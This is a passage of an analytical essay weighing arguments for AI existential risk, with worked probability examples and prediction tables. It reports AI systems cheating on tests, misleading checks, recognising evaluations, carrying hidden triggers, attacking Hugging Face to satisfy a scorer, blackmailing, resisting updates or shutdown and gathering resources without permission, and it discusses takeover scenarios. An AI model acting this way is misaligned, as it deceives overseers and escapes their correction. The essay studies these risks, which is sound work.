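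Changing the training instructions had the side effect that similar-looking instructions could set off the misbehaviour even when they meant the opposite. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the model learned from its own outputs or from examples that included reasoning, both of which are closer to how companies train their leading models. Dubiński and colleagues still think the remedies may be worthwhile, because they reduce the misbehaviour even when a trigger is present.

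More testing would catch some of these faults, since anyone who thought to ask about fishing trips would have found that one. A model that can detect when it is being tested is a harder problem. Aircraft engineers don't face it, because inspecting a wing doesn't hide its cracks. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested in some of Anthropic's pre-release evaluations. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it believed it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse.

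Whether Barnett and colleagues are right therefore depends on whether dangerous faults appear early, while the damage they can do is still limited. Experience with cars, planes and chatbots suggests that most faults do, but hidden triggers and models that recognise tests suggest that some might not.

### Any complex technology has faults

A sceptic might say that the same argument applies to almost anything. Few people would call power grids, banking systems or passenger jets existential risks, yet they all have faults that nobody foresaw, some of which will be serious, and such faults do more damage in bigger systems.

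The premise about coherence separates AI from these cases. An AI agent with an unwanted aim might evade engineers' attempts to correct it, which a failing power grid does not do. The agents in July tried to mislead what they thought was a check on their work. This answers the sceptic, but the argument then depends mostly on the claim that behaviour will be both persistent and destructive, which has much less evidence than the claim that training produces surprises. Any surprise can also be taken as support for the argument, which invites the objection that nothing could count against it.

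### A complaint from the other side

Some people who are more worried than Amodei think he has dismissed the stronger argument without understanding it. They say that power is useful in markets, in evolution and in war, regardless of what anyone discovers about current chatbots' personalities. Today's models may show little sign of seeking power because they are not yet very powerful. On this view, a system that never sought power as a means would be too weak to do the most ambitious things people want from AI. Even if one company built a strong system without this tendency, another could build a stronger one with it.

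Amodei can accept that the incentives exist and still deny that they will determine what a system does. A programming agent might correctly predict that taking over the world would give it more time and computers to finish some software, but have no tendency to attempt it, because training has shaped it to write code rather than to maximise the chance that the code gets written.

Amodei's critics have a stronger argument about competition. Even if developers can build capable systems that don't seek power, some may choose not to, or may be careless. But this argument relies on a different mechanism, the behavior of companies and governments, so it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about how training works. His claim is still uncertain, though. Today's models behave as if training had shaped their methods as well as their goals, but this is only moderate evidence about systems that work on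 their own for months.

### What the argument still assumes

Like other pooled arguments, this one fails the removal test, because it needs the claim that something in training will produce persistent, destructive behaviour.

The argument also assumes that many systems will share the same faults. If each system had its own unrelated faults, people could use the sound ones to watch and restrain the faulty ones. Amodei replies to this objection that AI companies train their models in similar ways and that most systems may derive from a handful of base models, so they could all fail together. He adds that even a few faulty systems might do great harm with weapons that are hard to defend against.

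Faults may also pass from one model to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but a model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. Companies often train models on text written by other models, so filtering out whatever looks harmful may not stop a fault from spreading.

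If cheating, lying and hostile talk all come from a single bad persona, they are one fault, and the list of things that could go wrong is shorter than it looks. A single remedy might then fix all of them, as Anthropic's change of instructions apparently did. Amodei's case is most worrying if the same faults appear in many systems but have separate causes. If the faults share a cause, treating the items on his list as independent chances of disaster would overstate the total risk.

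Finally, the argument assumes that at least one serious fault will escape detection until it is too late to correct. Hidden triggers and the weakness of some standard tests make this plausible. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code scored zero, on average, on the eight questions researchers most often use to detect emergent misalignment, although a broader test showed they had become more discriminatory. Better methods of looking inside models could undermine the assumption. Amodei wants companies to invest heavily in these methods, train models in good character, monitor them in use and publish the problems they find.

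Most of these measures would be useful whichever fault turned out to matter, which helps anyone who accepts the argument without knowing what will go wrong. The same uncertainty makes strict laws hard to write. Amodei favours starting with laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and adding stronger rules if evidence of more specific dangers appears. That order makes sense if the evidence arrives in time, and Barnett and colleagues also rely on timely evidence.

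## What remains of the case when one mechanism proves weak

The five arguments for steering AI draw on the same few premises: that AI will become very capable, that AI systems will pursue goals of their own, that training will fail to produce the behaviour people want, that the effects will last, and that people can do something useful now. Arguments that share a premise can fail together if that premise is wrong.

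| Argument | Great capability | AI pursues its own goals | Training misses its target | Lasting effects | Useful action now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of AI's effects | Yes | No | No | Only for claims about the far future | Yes |
| Superior capability and power | Yes | Only if AI itself takes control | Only if AI itself takes control | Yes | Yes |
| Instrumental convergence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
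| Specification error | Yes | Only for the worst outcomes | Yes | Only for the worst outcomes | Yes |
| Many possible failures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for the worst outcomes | Yes |

The argument from instrumental convergence depends on the premise that training is unreliable. Power would be useful even to a system with exactly the goal its designers chose, such as proving a theorem, but those designers also want the system to leave other people's computers alone. If training reliably taught it both, it would not steal computers to finish the proof.

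If training did work that well, the arguments from instrumental convergence, specification error and many possible failures would all fail together, so anyone who treats them as three separate reasons for concern is partly counting one assumption three times. The argument from superior capability would no longer apply to AI systems taking control for themselves, but it would still apply to coups and gradual disempowerment, which can happen with systems that do what their owners want. The argument from size would not be directly affected.

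The case would lose much less if power-seeking were the only mechanism that proved weak. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the idea that AI systems might want power, but not enough to wipe people out for it, and they regard the exact force of convergence arguments as unsettled. Even if those arguments have little force, a system could still do harm in pursuit of a high score, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, or because training had left it with a violent personality.

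All five arguments need the premises about capability and useful action. If AI stopped improving, they would all weaken. If people could do nothing useful, the arguments would give them a reason to worry about AI but no reason to try to steer it.

### How much risk is left

An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared premise can matter. Suppose that AI could lead to disaster by three independent routes: power-seeking, with a probability of 10%, faulty rewards, with 6%, and strange personalities, with 4%. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 minus the chance of avoiding all three:

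1 − (0.90 × 0.94 × 0.96) ≈ 18.8%.

Researchers then discover that advanced systems hardly ever seek power, which cuts that route to 1%. What remains depends on whether the discovery also affects the other two routes.

| | Power-seeking | Faulty rewards | Strange personalities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 10% | 6% | 4% | 18.8% |
| Discovery affects power-seeking only | 1% | 6% | 4% | 10.7% |
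| Discovery also halves the other two | 1% | 3% | 2% | 5.9% |

The reason systems don't seek power matters as much as the fact that they don't. If power is not much use for the tasks people give them, we have learned little about rewards or personalities, and more than half of the risk remains. If a new training method has made them considerate in general, the other routes should become less likely too, and less than a third of the risk remains.

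Evidence that lowers the probability of one route can raise the probability of another. AI systems that reliably obey are less likely to take over by themselves but more useful to someone planning a coup. If we add coups as a fourth independent route, and greater obedience raises their probability from 2% to 5%, the total falls from 20.4% to 10.6%. This is a smaller improvement than the fall from 18.8% to 5.9% without coups.

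None of the totals is small enough to ignore, but someone who thought an 18.8% risk only just justified a very expensive measure can't assume that a 5.9% risk does too.

### The sudden jump

Twice in this debate, many researchers have stopped relying on a premise that had once seemed central. One was that a single AI system would make a sudden jump in ability. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, traces how the argument of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* depended on it. A system that leapt far ahead of its rivals could gain a decisive strategic advantage, or enough power to dominate the world. The jump would also leave people no chance to learn by trial and error. And it made a "treacherous turn" more plausible, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong. If ability grew gradually, we would expect to catch weaker systems making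 clumsy attempts to deceive people.

Progress can be fast without jumping in this sense, so even continuous progress can leave people very little time. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. By that measure, chess programs jumped by a little over five years in 2007. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of world output over the last 10,000 years, which fits a single accelerating curve even though the industrial revolution looks sudden on that scale.

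Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capability but kept the concern about alignment. In their version, people gradually hand over the economy to many AI systems whose goals are slightly wrong, and human values lose their influence. This can happen if AI systems together become much more capable than people, even if no single system gains a lead over all the others.

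Even if people noticed faulty goals early on, while the systems were still weak, they might not fix them. A fault can be easy to see but hard to repair, and a company may keep using a system that works well enough to make money. This is a reasonable answer to the obvious objection that people would fix the goals in time, but it makes the outcome depend on how companies and governments behave. Adamczewski found that Christiano and Grace did not seem to take a position on whether the result would be an existential catastrophe. The new argument was compatible with Bostrom's conclusion but did not support assigning it the same probability.

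Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, revived the dispute. In her review, *More Was Possible*, Collier argues that without a radical break in progress, it is very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail. She points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff.

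*Contra Collier on IABIED* (the book's initials) defends him. It says the book's takeover story deliberately uses AIs that cannot improve themselves much until people have lost power. It also compares superintelligence to an asteroid detected late. People may know a lot about spacecraft, but they get only one attempt to deflect the asteroid, because failure would kill everyone. Similarly, a failed takeover by a weaker AI might teach people something, but it would not give them experience with a system strong enough to succeed.

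The comparison is a good reason to think that one failure could be final, but it doesn't show that the attempt is likely to fail. That depends on how far people can apply what they have learned from weaker systems. A commentator quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* argues that people would align a system slightly weaker than AGI, use it to help align the next one, and continue from there, so they would not have to align a superintelligence by themselves. This is much more hopeful than trying to do it in one step, but it requires the helper systems to work honestly, and the recent record of cheating puts that in some doubt.

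*Contra Collier on IABIED* accepts that gradual progress would help but raises another worry. An AI that is too weak to take over has no reason to plan a takeover, so the first system that could do it might also be the first to scheme. Behaviour could then change suddenly even if ability grew gradually. The reply doesn't treat this sudden change as essential to the case. But the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain requires some reason to think that lessons from weaker systems would fail for the first system able to take over. If a jump in ability is no longer that reason, the proposed jump in behaviour needs its own evidence.

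Dropping the jump weakens the case for urgency less than we might expect. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that in a gradual takeoff people would see what was happening before matters became desperate, and could test systems slightly below the human level and bring in governments. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the speed of takeoff does not affect the outcome, but that people must act soon because it might be fast. The second point is convincing even if we reject the first. A 10% chance of having only two years would be a good reason to start now, whatever we expect in the other 90% of cases.

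The choice of remedy changes most. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier says this proposal follows from specific beliefs, such as the belief that the danger will come from a single AI that no other system can monitor or counter. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that she exaggerates the burden, since eight such chips cost over $200,000 and few people own that many. A lighter burden makes the rule easier to accept, but it doesn't show that the rule is necessary if weaker systems give warning and people can correct them.

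Someone who puts the chance of ruin at 10% could still favour a global moratorium if they think nothing else would reduce that chance. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill accepts that this view is consistent but says he knows nobody who holds it. Its holder would have to show that lesser measures would fail, which is harder after giving up the claim that AI capabilities will jump.

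### The single-minded maximiser

The other premise was that a sufficiently intelligent system would behave as if it were maximising a single utility function. Many researchers adopted it before anyone knew how to build advanced AI, when they were looking for something they could safely assume about every possible design.

The usual reason for treating an intelligent system as a maximiser was that inconsistent preferences can make an agent lose money. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay £1 for each swap it likes. Someone can trade it a banana for its cherry, then an apple for the banana, then the original cherry for the apple, leaving it with the same cherry and £3 less. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that if an agent's preferences avoid such loops and meet a few other conditions, there is a function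 *u* such that the agent always prefers the option with the highest expected value of *u*. An intelligent system would presumably avoid such losses, so it seemed safe to assume that it would maximise some function of this kind.

But the theorem puts almost no limit on what *u* can be. A system that writes one poem and then switches itself off is maximising a function that gives 1 to doing exactly that and 0 to everything else. It is consistent, and world domination would not help it. To get a dangerous maximiser, we have to add two assumptions that don't follow from consistency: that *u* depends on the state of the world far into the future, and that more of whatever it values is always better.

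Later arguments replaced this mathematical premise with a practical one. Companies want AI systems that can work towards a goal for weeks, so they will train systems to keep to their aims, and some of those aims may be wrong. Carlsmith's conditions for going rogue and Amodei's pooled argument both need only this weaker kind of consistency. It is better supported because people can observe it, but whether systems have it depends on what companies decide to build. Unless every capable system has to be a maximiser, a company could avoid some of the danger by building systems for shorter and more closely supervised tasks, though it might lose customers.

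The change also makes a small mistake less likely to be fatal. A maximiser pushes its function as far as it can, so it may sacrifice anything its designers left out. If a system has many motives and one is bad, the others may still restrain it, as they do in most people. The new argument is still no less urgent, because its evidence comes from systems that companies already use.

The two pictures lead to different remedies. With a maximiser, the main task is to find exactly the right function before switching the system on. Anthropic instead trains Claude on a "constitution", a document that explains values and principles and encourages the model to think of itself as an ethical, balanced person. Amodei expects this to generalise better than a list of rules. The approach is sensible if training mostly selects among humanlike characters. But if a system were already maximising some other goal,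 the document might only teach it to act like a good AI while people were watching. This is partly why Amodei wants to look inside models, where inspection may reveal a flaw that doesn't yet show in their behaviour.

### Justification drift

People continued to think that AI was dangerous after both premises had lost support. In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel had warned that justification drift, in which a conclusion stays fixed while the reasons for it change, could be a "check engine light". He thought the effective altruism community was especially at risk because AI was fun to talk about and interest in it had become part of the culture. He added that sceptical AI researchers rarely took the time to explain their disagreements in detail, that other doubters were afraid of sounding ignorant, and that no one could yet check the community's work against results because it concerned the long-run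 future.

In a 2020 online question-and-answer session, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel was confident that average views had shifted over the previous three years. People had become less likely to expect a sudden jump or very early AGI, and their concerns had become more varied. He felt that something had gone wrong with the community's reasoning but wasn't sure what. New evidence could not fully explain the shift, because people could have published many of the arguments for gradual progress over a decade earlier, and some had.

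One participant replied that few people had changed their minds, but that a younger generation had arrived, often with a background in machine learning, and tended to agree more with Christiano than with MIRI. If that is right, the reasons changed because different people were giving them, and no one had to invent a new defence for an old belief.

Rohin Shah, one of the younger researchers named in the reply, corrected part of it by pointing out that he, Adam Gleave and Christiano had not started out in machine learning. He suspected that they had all chosen it because they disagreed with MIRI's approach and thought their own would achieve more. This makes their views look more like the result of reasoning and less like a product of their training. But their views still aren't fully independent, because people who found every argument for AI risk unconvincing mostly did not join the field.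 If an old argument attracts people who then reject it, find another and stay, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from people who reached the same view separately.

A surviving argument is less likely to be a rationalisation if someone stated it before the old one came into doubt, if it rests on separate grounds, and if those grounds support the same conclusion. If those grounds support only a weaker conclusion, people should have weakened theirs too.

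Christiano and Grace's gradual argument holds up fairly well. The participant who replied to Garfinkel remembered Christiano's approach as already visible in 2016, and Wiener had warned about machines with the wrong purpose in 1960 without assuming that one of them would leap ahead of the rest. The gradual argument is only partly independent of Bostrom's, because it still assumes that training misses its target, but its supporters rightly claimed less than he had.

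Amodei made his argument after many people had given up on maximisers. Much of his evidence concerns language models that did not exist in 2014, so the timing is less suspicious than it would be if he had relied on facts everyone knew then. He also reaches a more moderate conclusion than the one he rejects.

Collier's main complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares is harder to answer: Yudkowsky's assumption about how people build AI has reversed, but his conclusion is the same. In 2006 he assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand, and he argued that its values would change drastically as it rapidly improved itself. In their 2025 book, he and Soares say that developers grow AI systems rather than write them, and they use this as evidence that the systems will have strange values nobody can control. They could reply that the danger lies in superintelligence itself, however people build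 it, but Collier asks why they then spend a chapter on how present systems work. She also argues that growing an AI from human writing could make its values less alien.

The newer argument could still be correct, since people sometimes find good reasons for things they already believe. But readers should judge it without giving it extra credit because its defenders have held the same conclusion for 20 years.

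### Acting before the mechanism is clear

Garfinkel added that the community might have made roughly the right decisions about AI even if its reasoning was poor, because so few people were working on the problem in 2017. He thought people should still be nervous about being right for poor reasons. Mistaken reasoning may do little harm when people are deciding whether to fund a few more researchers, but it can do much more harm when they are deciding which laws to pass.

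*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes an "ultra-minimal" argument for being careful and finding out more, starting from the claim that superintelligence is only a matter of time. Like the argument from size, it can survive the loss of any one mechanism but doesn't establish which measures a government should take. Limiting chips makes most sense if one system might leap ahead, inspecting training rewards makes most sense if the rewards are the problem, and keeping human soldiers in the army makes most sense if the problem is a coup.

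Amodei makes a similar distinction between voluntary measures and laws. He thinks companies should obviously take voluntary precautions, but laws also bind people who doubt the danger and may turn out to be right. Detailed rules written too early might lead to what he calls "safety theater", tests that waste effort without making anyone safer. Before governments impose much stronger rules, he therefore wants better evidence that a danger is close and enough detail about it to write a rule that could work. Until then he favours disclosure laws, with exemptions for smaller companies that are unlikely to build the most advanced models.

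Disclosure should produce evidence about which mechanisms matter. But that evidence is much more likely to arrive in time if progress is gradual, so Amodei's advice depends partly on the sudden jump not happening. The evidence could also come too late if a model hid its faults until it was powerful.

One way to allow for this is to prepare stronger measures without using them yet. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes a summary of the book that proposes, as a fallback for readers who reject an immediate halt, building the ability to pause AI development later. Governments could track large collections of chips, agree on how to check one another's compliance, and decide in advance who could order a pause. This would cost far less than a halt and would save time if a serious warning came. It would also give governments new power over AI, so anyone who fears an AI-enabled coup would want courts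 or other countries to have a say in how that power was used.

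## Which arguments make testable predictions

Disclosure laws, incident reports and experiments help us choose between two views only if the views lead us to expect different things. An observation tests a view when it is more likely if that view is true than if a rival is true. How much more likely it is determines how far we should change our minds.

### What one observation is worth

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the view that advanced AI systems will try to take power, and a 90% chance to the view that they won't. Researchers then catch a model cheating on a test. If the power-seeking view is true, there was a 90% chance that they would have caught one by now. If it is false, there was still a 60% chance, because models might cheat for other reasons. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability of the power-seeking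 view:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%.

The power-seeking view led us to expect almost exactly this cheating, but the incident raises the view's probability by only about four percentage points, because the rival view also made the cheating fairly likely. If both views had made it 90% likely, the probability would have stayed at 10%, however alarming the incident was. It would take six independent observations as strong as this one to raise the view's probability above 50%.

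If the researchers had looked equally hard and found no cheating, the probability would have fallen from 10% to about 3%. So someone who raises their estimate a little after each incident also has to lower it when an incident they expected doesn't happen, sometimes by a larger amount.

### A bet on a mathematics medal

People in this debate rarely write down such numbers in advance, but Yudkowsky and Christiano once did. In late 2021 they estimated the chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16% and Christiano said 8%. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* explained beforehand how each result should change people's trust in the two forecasters. A gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's estimate, so someone who had trusted them equally might then give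 Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI won gold, Christiano's weight relative to Yudkowsky's would rise by only about 10%, since both expected that result. Christiano later added that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, so a smaller change would also be reasonable.

In 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Yudkowsky won. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals provide little evidence about progress in AI. The five problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had managed. The medals could still be a fair test of two forecasts from 2021, even if they were a poor way to find out whether the newest systems could do something their immediate predecessors couldn't.

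The bet didn't test whether AI will kill everyone, and Christiano thought it had little bearing on deep questions about intelligence. To allow a more surprising prediction, he and Yudkowsky looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely. They found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days". Yudkowsky replied that he had named several things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noticed that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

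### The charge that the theory predicts nothing

Barnett and colleagues think this difficulty is a serious fault in Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. They ask what the theory implies about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, and don't expect anyone to produce the superintelligence itself as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that when developers train AI by present methods, its preferences have no simple, predictable relationship to what the developers wanted. That is a claim about training, so today's models ought to provide evidence for or against it. Barnett and colleagues say the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligent systems.

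Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or that models with today's abilities would be so easy to make friendly. When such evidence appeared, Yudkowsky and Soares said their views had been compatible with it all along. Barnett and colleagues don't decide whether the two reinterpreted their old claims or whether those claims were too vague to rule anything out.

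Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from present models in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on the website for their book. They distinguish an AI that deeply wants to help from one with strange drives that happen to make it helpful in ordinary conditions. Both kinds of AI would usually behave well, so Yudkowsky and Soares look at unusual situations and list six worrying cases. These are blackmail, cheating, flattery, Grok's antisemitism, chatbots that fed some users' delusions, and an invented scenario in which nine of ten models showed, or acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid being updated.

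So the theory does imply that the good behaviour of present systems should break down in odd ways when conditions are unusual. But this is a loose prediction, and Yudkowsky and Soares compiled the list after the events.

### Alien drives or human ones

Yudkowsky and Soares say the six cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. They contrast this with the theory that "it's easy to make AIs nice". Barnett and colleagues reply that people do such things too, which instead compares alien drives with human drives.

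Suppose we give each of the three theories a probability of one third, and that a list like this was 80% likely if models have alien drives, 80% likely if they have human ones, and 20% likely if it is easy to make them nice. After seeing the list, we should give the "easy" theory 11% and the other two 44% each. Yudkowsky and Soares could truthfully say that the evidence had supported their theory, and Barnett and colleagues that it had done nothing to show that the drives were alien rather than human.

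Barnett and colleagues go further and say that every case favours human drives. Their claim is convincing for Grok, since a model can learn antisemitism from human writing. It is less convincing for flattery, because a reward based on users' approval could make almost any kind of mind flatter them.

The same page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website has stranger examples that Barnett and colleagues don't discuss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to try to protect them. Conversations between models turned into gibberish. GPT-5 wrote terrible prose that other models considered delightful. These examples are harder to explain as imitation of people, but they are also less clearly evidence of drives. The box may have been a bad way of pursuing an ordinary aim. The prose is perhaps the best evidence of the three, because the models seem to share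 a preference that people don't have.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to "jailbreaks", inputs that people design to make a model ignore its rules. Barnett and colleagues answer that we have no reason to expect a superintelligent system to operate where inputs are chosen to make it fail. This answer is reasonable for accidents, but criminals and hostile governments would have good reasons to look for such inputs.

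Whether an AI's drives are alien may not determine how dangerous it is. Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares, who seem to favour making people more intelligent, should also accept superintelligent AI if it is morally similar to people. But someone who worries about giving any person absolute power, as in Ngo's human safety problem, would also worry about a humanlike superintelligence. Alien drives don't guarantee a disaster either. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with strange drives might still reject chances to take power, though he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on this. For anyone deciding how to steer AI, testing directly whether systems reject such chances is probably more useful than asking whether their drives are humanlike.

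### How much good behaviour counts

Yudkowsky and Soares consider language models "noisy sources of evidence". They think a model's friendly statements reveal little about what is going on inside it, because developers keep training it until it says such things. Barnett and colleagues object that we could dismiss anyone's good behaviour in this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but we don't take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

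The cookies barely help us tell the two explanations apart, because a poisoner would bring them too. We trust the colleague because we know from experience that hardly any colleagues are poisoners. We have no such experience with superintelligent systems, so the comparison assumes the low starting probability that Yudkowsky and Soares dispute.

Lapses should count for more than good behavior. Suppose a friendly model passes a demanding test 99% of the time, and a model with hidden strange drives passes 95% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that a model is friendly by about 1.04 (0.99/0.95). A failure multiplies the odds that it has strange drives by five (0.05/0.01), so it would take about 39 passes to cancel out one failure.

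Thirty-nine passes are few compared with the conversations that millions of people have with these models every day. The rarity of murderous plots in those conversations would be overwhelming evidence of friendliness if each one were a separate demanding test, but a million requests for recipes test much the same thing a million times. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them would pass whichever view is right, so its passes wouldn't favour either one. Varied tests that models can't recognise would therefore provide far more evidence than another million ordinary conversations.

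Barnett and colleagues have a rival theory, which predicts that "you do get what you train for". They argue that evolution could shape people's motives only through genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network, which makes it more like a person's learning than like evolution. As an example, they say we can predict with high reliability that someone raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will think so too.

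We could test this by giving both sides a description of a model's training and asking them to predict in advance how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. In experiments, training GPT-4o on insecure code led it to recommend enslaving humanity. This counts somewhat against Barnett and colleagues' theory, since few people would have predicted it from the training examples. If forecasters learned to predict such effects reliably, these results would no longer count against the theory.

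### Is everyone equally untested?

Some defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory is falsifiable only relative to a rival. Imagine three people in a house beside a rising river. One thinks the water will reach the door tonight and the house will collapse. Another thinks the water will reach the door but the house will stand. The third thinks the rain is about to stop. When the water reaches the door, the third person is proved wrong, but this doesn't settle which of the other two is right. Neither of them can fairly call the other's theory untestable.

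On this account, a sceptic's view is as untested as Yudkowsky's if both predict that models will become more capable and occasionally misbehave. People who expected little AI progress have already done worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews forecasts from 2022 by 169 experts and "superforecasters", people chosen for their skill at prediction. The superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by July 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

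The reply is right about tests, but it doesn't justify much confidence. If no evidence has separated two views, their relative probabilities should not have changed. Anyone nearly certain of doom must therefore have got that certainty from theoretical arguments. The same is true of anyone nearly certain of safety, unless they can rely on the record of earlier technologies, which is long and mostly reassuring. Part of the dispute is whether that record applies to machines more capable than people.

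Two views can also differ in how easily evidence could refute them. A single serious attempt would refute "AI will never try to take over", but "AI will one day try" could still be true after many years without one. Those years are still some evidence against the second view if it includes dates. Suppose someone gives both views a 50% chance and thinks that, if an attempt is coming, it is equally likely at any time in the next 50 years. After 10 years without one, they should lower their estimate for "AI will one day try" to about 44%. If its defenders won't say when to expect an attempt, we can't make even this small correction.

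Successful forecasts should also count as evidence only for the premises that produced them. Suppose that in 2015 someone thought there was a 20% chance of very capable AI and a 10% chance that such AI, if it came, would seize power, for a total risk of 2%. By 2026 they have raised their estimate for very capable AI to 90%. Their total risk is now 9%, though they have learned nothing about whether such AI would seize power. Someone else who gave the same estimates for very capable AI, but only a 1% chance that it would seize power, would see their total rise from 0.2% to 0.9%. The two would still disagree by a factor of ten.

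The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and their views on long-term risk. Many of those questions were about energy or weapons, so this was a weak test of who understands AI. Still, the result gives us little reason to trust either side's predictions about 2100 based on its accuracy about 2025.

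Readers of Barnett and colleagues also argued about motives. Barnett and colleagues run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, while MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, would probably lose donations if it announced that the risk was low. These incentives don't change how likely any observation is under either view, but they give both sides a reason to choose the observations that suit them, which is another reason to write down predictions before the results come in.

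### Predicting a win without the moves

The other reply is that we can sometimes predict how a process will end even when we can't predict the steps. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gives the hypothetical example of chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player can't guess Kasparov's next move but can predict that he will win. A draw or a loss would count against that prediction. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport may not be able to predict any of the turns, but he knows where the car will end up.

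Someone might have no idea what AI systems will do next year and still predict that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligent one. A prediction about the end of a process can be meaningful by itself, but it is harder to say what justifies confidence in it.

One of Yudkowsky's readers points out that we trust Kasparov because of his track record. Chess ratings, which are calculated from past games, turn such records into forecasts. Under the usual system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. If a friend assured us that an unknown teenager would beat Kasparov, we would ask about her past results. No superintelligent system has a record against humanity. Computers have an excellent record against people at chess, but chess has fixed rules, and the programs play to win because people designed them to.

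The analogy also relies on knowing what someone wants. Yudkowsky says he can predict the result because he knows that Kasparov is trying to win and that the friend driving him to the airport wants him to catch his flight. A brilliant driver with unknown intentions could take the car anywhere. People disagree about what advanced AI would intend. The chess reply therefore supports the claim that a superintelligent system could defeat people if it tried, but not the claim that it would try.

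Most well-supported predictions about how a process will end come with some predictions about its middle. A strong chess player can look at the board after 20 moves and say who is ahead. A passenger being driven to the airport should see more signs for it as the journey goes on, and would be right to worry if he saw none. Scientists who forecast the climate of 2100 also forecast the climate of 2050, even though they can't say whether it will rain next month. Radioactive decay is one exception. An atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, but nothing beforehand shows when. Physicists can predict this because they have a record of past cases, having watched enormous numbers of such atoms.

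A comment under *Belief in Intelligence* suggests how the idea could lead to an experiment. If we set a thermostat to 20°C, we can't predict when the heating will come on, but we can predict the temperature. Even if we couldn't see inside the thermostat, we could tell that something was controlling the temperature, because the result stayed the same while the actions varied.

Researchers could look for the same pattern in AI agents by giving them many unrelated tasks, blocking different routes each time, and checking whether they kept reaching a result nobody had asked for. The agents in the Hugging Face incident kept finding new ways to satisfy an imagined scorer, which suggests that they shared the aim of passing. If agents repeatedly ended up with much more computing power than their tasks required, whichever routes were blocked, that would suggest a tendency to gain resources. This would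 be a small-scale version of the chess master's win, and researchers could observe it before the stakes were high.

### What the five arguments predict

The table gives one set of predictions for each argument. Some defenders of these arguments would choose other tests, but each set in the table differs from what a rival view predicts.

| Argument | What it predicts | By when | Main rival | What would count against it | Position in late 2026 |
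|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of AI's effects | AI changes work, output and institutions about as much as industry did | Over decades, with signs in national output well before the end | AI is a useful tool with limited effects, like the spreadsheet | Decades of wide use with little change in output or institutions | Open: abilities have grown quickly, but most organisations have barely begun to reorganise |
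| Superior capability and power | AI surpasses people at tasks that bring power, and people lose control of important decisions | Within years or decades of AI surpassing them | People keep control, however capable AI becomes | People go on overruling much more capable systems, even when it is costly | Growing capability supports part of it; there is little evidence yet on lasting loss of control |
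| Instrumental convergence | Agents with unrelated goals resist shutdown and gain resources more often when this helps the goal and is likely to work | Already testable in agents that can plan | Resistance comes from role-play, confusion or trained habits | Capable agents understand that resistance would help and succeed, but still don't resist | Mixed: some resistance vanished after one clear instruction, but agents have gathered resources without permission |
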